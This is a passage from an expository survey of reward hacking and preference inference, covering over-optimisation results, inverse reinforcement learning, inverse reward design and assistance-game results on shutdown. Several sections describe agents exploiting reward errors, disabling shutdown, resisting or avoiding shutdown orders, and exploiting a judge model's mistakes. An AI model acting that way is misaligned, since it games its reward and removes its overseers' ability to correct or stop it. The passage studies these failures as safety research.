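Averaging several reward models reduces some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average zero, optimising the mean of $n$ models approaches the result of optimising the true utility, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Reward models that share a base model or training data often make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those. For example, if every model gives too much reward for disabling shutdown, their average does too.

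### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether more optimisation keeps increasing utility depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose that the reward is the utility plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected utility of an outcome is then half its reward. If we pick the outcome with the highest reward from 1,000 random ones, its reward averages about 4.6 and its utility about 2.3. Choosing outcomes with higher rewards therefore still increases expected utility, though by less than the reward increases.

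An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than this. Suppose instead that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1. An enormous reward then almost always comes from an enormous error, and is hardly any evidence about the utility. As an agent searches more widely for high rewards, the utility of what it finds falls back towards the average.

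A KL penalty doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed reward errors. To raise the average error by 10, a policy can choose outcomes with errors above 10,000 once in a thousand times. The base policy produces such outcomes once in 100 million times, but the divergence is only 0.01 nats. Choosing rarer outcomes with larger errors makes the divergence even smaller. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the base policy and gaining no utility. Cross and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues (2024) for conditions under which this "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

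Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. In the grid example, a cap of 1 would give disabling the shutdowns the same reward as fixing a fault. Even with unlimited $k$, the agent would then disable them only two times in a million, because the penalty leaves the relative odds of tied behaviours unchanged. But the cap also removes any incentive for real achievements above it, and the alignment condition still fails because of the tie.

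### Correlated proxies

A designer may know only that the reward correlates with utility in past behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure this correlation over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has lower utility than the reference policy.

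Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and rescale reward and utility so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let $L$ be the number of times as often the new policy visits each state and action as the reference policy does. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average of $(L-1)^2$ under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the improvement in utility is at least

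$$\rho\,J_r(\pi)-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-J_r(\pi)^2},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the new policy's average reward per step, with discounted weights that add up to 1.

This follows from splitting the utility into a part proportional to the reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes $\rho J_r(\pi)$. In the worst case, the second part is as low as possible where the new policy spends extra time that the reward doesn't explain. The last square root measures how much of the change in behaviour the reward doesn't explain.

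Suppose the reference policy visits 100 states equally often, the reward is 1 in half of them and −1 in the rest, and the correlation between reward and utility is 0.8. An agent that divides its time equally among the 50 good states has $J_r=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, so its utility rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations. An agent that stays in one of these states forever also has $J_r=1$, but its $\chi^2$ is 99, and its utility could fall by 5.1 standard deviations. This is possible because, even with a correlation of 0.8, one state can have a good reward and terrible utility, like the crash at the railway junction.

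Laidlaw and colleagues proposed maximising the reward minus a penalty on the square root of $\chi^2$. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case utility among all functions with the given correlation, and report better worst-case results in five environments. Both methods need a reference policy that is worth improving on and an estimate of the correlation, which requires some information about the utility. Past correlation provides no evidence about states the reference policy never reaches, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that reaches them. This is a severe restriction for an agent that is supposed to find unfamiliar ways to achieve a long-run outcome.

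### Measured over-optimisation

Leo Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They couldn't observe human preferences directly, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the utility. They trained proxy models on labels from the gold model and optimised language models against the proxies. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and then fell.

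Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of training data affects the highest gold reward that optimisation can reach. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and had the proxy pick the best of $N$ of them (*best-of-N*), varying $N$ to find where the average gold reward was highest.

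This peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the evidence against it was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added noise to the judgements, and when they replaced best-of-N with the $e^{kr}$ weighting used in the grid example.

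A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that the utilities of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $a$ of them are relevant to any one prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with KL divergence $K$ from the base policy can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2aM)\}}.$$

If every comparison is relevant ($a=1$), this limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Raising it by the same amount again would take about a billion comparisons. Like the information bound, the model treats the utilities of responses as independent, so it may underestimate the limit for learners that generalise well. But the trained proxies can generalise, and they followed the same kind of curve.

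The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 13 nats if all are relevant, and about 6 if only one in a thousand is. A designer can apply this rule without observing utility, but has to guess $a$ and assume that the errors have no heavy tail.

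Common training methods may get less reward than such a budget allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the reward from several methods with the highest possible at each divergence. Best-of-N came close to the limit, though at high divergence this took almost 10,000 responses per prompt. Three widely used training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it. The experiments measured success with a single reward, so they don't show how much a proxy's errors would have reduced utility.

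In all these experiments, researchers could find the peak because the gold model scored every response immediately. A designer who cares about outcomes decades away has no such scores. In the grid example, expected reward rises with every row of the table, so a designer who saw only the reward could not tell that utility peaked near $k=2.6$.

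## Inferring the hidden utility

Most of the rewards discussed so far were fixed before the agent began to optimise them. The alternative is to leave the utility open. The agent starts with prior probabilities for the utilities a person might have, and treats what the person does as evidence about which is right. Behaviour, choices between options, orders and even a reward that the person wrote down can all count. If $D$ is the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

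$$P(u\mid D)\propto P(D\mid u)\,P(u).$$

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the agent's updated probabilities. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the posterior, and updates again when more evidence arrives. If the prior and $P(D\mid u)$ are both right, no other use of the evidence does better on average. Most of the difficulty is in $P(D\mid u)$, which models how people with different utilities behave.

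### One behaviour, many utilities

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone's optimal behaviour reveals their objective. In general it doesn't, because any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, and also under one that rewards whatever the person does in each state.

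Behaviour that varies is more informative. Cao and colleagues assume that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$. Here $Q$ is the total the person expects from the action, now and later, and $\lambda$ measures how random the choices are. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can work out the differences in $Q$ from how often the person takes each action, but not how $Q$ divides into immediate reward and future value. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

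$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

produces exactly the observed policy $\pi$. The last two terms are potential shaping with the sign reversed, so one number per state remains free.

Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and a farmer can either plant a field, at a cost of $c$ this year and a gain of $h$ next year, or leave it alone for 0. The log-odds of planting are $-c+\gamma h$. Here are two utilities the farmer might have:

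| Cost of planting | Value of the harvest | Chance of planting if $\gamma=0.9$ | Chance of planting if $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 69% | 60% |

An observer can't distinguish the two rows by watching a farmer with a discount factor of 0.9, but can by watching a second farmer who has the same utility and a discount factor of 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people share a utility but have different discount factors, or face different enough transition probabilities, their behaviour determines the utility up to an added constant. One person may be enough if the reward stays the same over time and the deadline is known, since people look less far ahead as a deadline approaches. An observer who can choose the environments doesn't need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016)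 gives a method for $d$ states and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in which the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

Small errors in the data can still cause large errors in the estimate. The observer estimates the value of the harvest by dividing the difference between the two farmers' log-odds by the difference between their discount factors. If those factors are 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds changes the estimate by 1.

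The theorem also relies on the strong assumptions that people act optimally apart from random noise of a known size, and that the observer knows how they discount the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the main earlier papers on identifiability all assume exponential discounting, with a fixed discount factor. Someone doesn't discount this way if they would take £100 today over £110 next week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year later.

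According to Cao and colleagues, many popular IRL methods assume even less foresight, tacitly treating the person as caring only about immediate reward. Such a method would infer that the farmer enjoys planting for its own sake, much as the Atari agent's learned reward made the top of the ladder a goal in itself.

### Preferences or mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person by a utility and a *planner*, the rule that turns the utility into behaviour, including any biases. Any utility can be made to fit any behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner.

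Suppose the farmer in the first row of the table instead gains 1 from planting and loses 2 from the harvest, but plans perversely and tends to choose the worse option. The log-odds of planting are still $-(1-2\gamma)=-1+2\gamma$. The two explanations imply the same behavior at every discount factor and in every other environment, so the extra observations that helped Cao and colleagues don't help here.

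A preference for simple explanations would barely help a learner rule out the perverse farmer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Inserting two minus signs turns a program for the sensible utility and planner into one for their opposites, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows this policy, or that they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation has to say how strong each bias is, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that these absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one as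 a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The result about opposites needs only a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

An agent that rules out no utility function also can't avoid the risk of a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. Whatever policy it follows, there is some utility under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any utility.

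The perverse farmer is implausible, but everyday cases are less clear. Suppose someone never buys cake but always eats it when offered. They may want to avoid sugar and give in to temptation, or they may love cake and worry too much when shopping. A helpful robot should hide the cake in the first case and serve it in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as roughly rational that it can't get from observation alone. People must share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. A language model has presumably learned many of them from human writing. But someone still has to decide that judgements about rationality determine what a person wants, and those judgements vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

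### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward that a designer wrote as one more piece of evidence. Alice tested her robot on dirt and grass, so the robot should take her reward as a statement about dirt and grass, and not about lava. The method has three steps:

1. Assume that the reward worked in training. The better the behaviour that a reward $\tilde r$ produces in the training environment, judged by the true utility $u$, the more likely Alice is to have written it: $P(\tilde r\mid u)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid\tilde r]\big)$. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards.
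2. Apply Bayes' rule to get a posterior over utilities. There was no lava in training, so Alice's reward provides no evidence about its value, and the posterior for lava is as wide as the prior.
3. Draw a sample of utilities from the posterior, and choose the plan that does best under the least favourable of them.

The third step is necessary because an agent that maximises expected utility ignores how wide the posterior is. Suppose that going around the lava is worth 5, and crossing it is worth 7 plus the value of lava, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10:

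| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Across | −3 | 7 | 17 | 7 | −3 |

The shortcut has the higher average utility, so a robot that maximised expected utility would drive into the lava. The cautious robot goes around, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that turned out to be a pot of gold.

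The experiments tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In one version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain type, and the designer based the reward on examples that contained no lava. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

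Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, and they avoided it reliably when the features were simple indicators. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true utility, and it assumes that designers make random errors, not systematic ones.

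*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among three simulated human annotators (one steady, one mildly fooled by traps, one erratic) and reduces the reward where their scores differ. Like averaging reward models, this doesn't help with mistakes that all the annotators share.

### When asking is worth its cost

A robot that is unsure about lava could also ask Alice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's utility, but only the human knows that utility. The robot knows a set of possible utilities and their prior probabilities. It gains nothing by fooling the human, because that doesn't make the human better off, but it can gain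 by watching the human and asking questions.

Suppose the grain-store robot can dry the grain at high heat. This is worth 4 if the owner wants flour and −6 if the owner wants seed, because the heat stops seeds from sprouting. Leaving the grain alone is worth 0. The robot thinks the owner wants flour with probability $p$, and a question takes up 0.6 of the owner's time:

| Probability of flour | Heat without asking | Leave alone | Ask first |
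|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.2 |

Asking gains an average of $4p$ compared with leaving the grain alone, and $6(1-p)$ compared with heating it at once. Asking is worthwhile if both gains exceed its cost, which here means that $p$ is between 0.15 and 0.9.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where the robot loses nothing by asking the human. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human decides rationally, letting the human decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't resist being switched off, because the human's attempt to do so is evidence that the plan is bad.

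### If the model of the human is wrong

People don't always decide rationally. Suppose a robot loses nothing by letting the owner of the grain make the final decision, but the owner gets it wrong 10% of the time. A robot that is more than 93% sure about flour does better to heat the grain without waiting. If the owner is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 78%. Acting without waiting for a person can be reasonable. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that underestimates how often its owner is right will override good decisions.

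A robot can also misread what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks to go, one shape needs the next block at the side. The other is an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, and so that someone who wants an L picks the side half the time. If its prior probability for the first shape is $b$, then after it sees a block placed at the side, the probability is

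$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b=0.25$ this is 0.4, so the robot still adds a block on top and completes an L. If the person starts with a block on top, the result is also an L. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no action by the person can lead to the right shape.

The robot does better if it assumes that people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so someone who puts it at the side must want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning leads to optimal play in games where each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. If the person wasn't trying to signal anything, the robot may read too much into the placement, though they argue that this at least gives the person more control over the outcome.

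### If the prior leaves out the truth

If a robot gives a possible utility function zero prior probability, no evidence can raise that probability. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a plan has utility 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe alternative has utility 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the plan's two possible values are 2 and 54. Since both exceed 1, the faulty robot prefers the plan whatever it learns, and ignores every order, including an order to shut down. This creates a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average, even if the human gives the best possible orders.

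Requiring the robot to obey the shutdown order restores the expected utility to 0.9 in this example. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the order works, it will. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward also makes a working robot shut itself down.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. It is therefore safer to include too many features than too few. A robot that estimates the human's preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that best explain the orders so far, should nearly always follow the first order it gets. If it is about to refuse that order, they suggest, its model is probably missing something.

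### If the agent becomes confident

As the grain-store robot learns about its owner, $p$ moves towards 0 or 1 and the robot stops asking. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots obeyed less as they learned, until they followed only optimal orders. Milli and colleagues also prove that, if its model is correct, such a robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human makes mistakes. But a robot with a wrong model stops listening when it most needs correction.

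In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. But the robot does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with none will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational.

The guarantee that a robot in an assistance game will accept shutdown may depend on many assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves it under four conditions, including that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task reward only decides between actions that the safety rewards permit. This doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty,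 so it keeps even a confident agent under control, but designers have to specify correctly what counts as interfering with the off switch.

### If the human doesn't know the answer

An answer unrelated to the utility is worthless. If the owner of the grain decides by tossing a coin, waiting for the decision is worth half as much as heating the grain at once, so it can't be better than the better of heating the grain and leaving it alone. Answers about long-run outcomes can easily have this problem. Few people could say, for example, whether draining a marsh will leave a valley better off in fifty years.

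It helps to ask about ends instead of means. The owner may not know the best temperature but surely knows whether the grain is for flour or seed, and the robot can work out the temperature from that. This fails if the owner has no settled preference. The assistance game assumes that the human has a complete utility function that the robot doesn't know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that agents should also allow for options people can't compare. An agent that doesn't will treat an arbitrary choice as evidence of a real preference. If no experiment can reveal a utility, the human has no better access to it than the agent does.

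### Learning that continues

Marklund and colleagues' information bound applies to an agent with a fixed objective. An agent that keeps asking people questions can first find out which outcomes are attainable and then ask only about those. In the earlier example, where 1% of outcomes were safe, asking about attainable outcomes one by one would turn up a safe one after 100 questions on average, while a fixed reward needed millions of bits. This works only if the agent asks before it acts and people can judge the outcomes from its descriptions.

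People's preferences may also change while the agent learns. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the human acts on a new preference, and the assistant sees the action and responds. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players whose total utility approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, or as $T^{-1/2}$ if the players agree on a code in advance. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

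Two of the conditions are hard to meet for long-run outcomes. The assistant must learn after each round how much utility its response produced, which a designer can't provide when the outcome comes late. The preferences also must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning when preferences do depend on earlier rounds, and an assistant that works with someone for years will probably influence what that person wants.

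*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest practical test so far. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of *Minecraft* without knowing what the house should look like. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed at first were wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm instead trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next action, and uses the predictions to plan ahead.

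To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. Models that simply maximised reward predicted real players badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated players predicted them well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came close to real players on both counts. Working with this simulated human on new houses, the assistants performed as follows:

| Assistant | Human actions needed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
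|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They also noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

These results show that an agent can act usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. However, the training goals were houses of the same kind as the test goals, so the agent's prior was roughly accurate, and the simulator had access to the true goal and scored every block immediately. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a second language model that is given the user's hidden task and judges whether the conversation accomplished it. This would give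 the chatbot an incentive to ask clarifying questions and less incentive to deceive the user. But its reward would be the judge's verdict, so it could still gain from the judge's mistakes.
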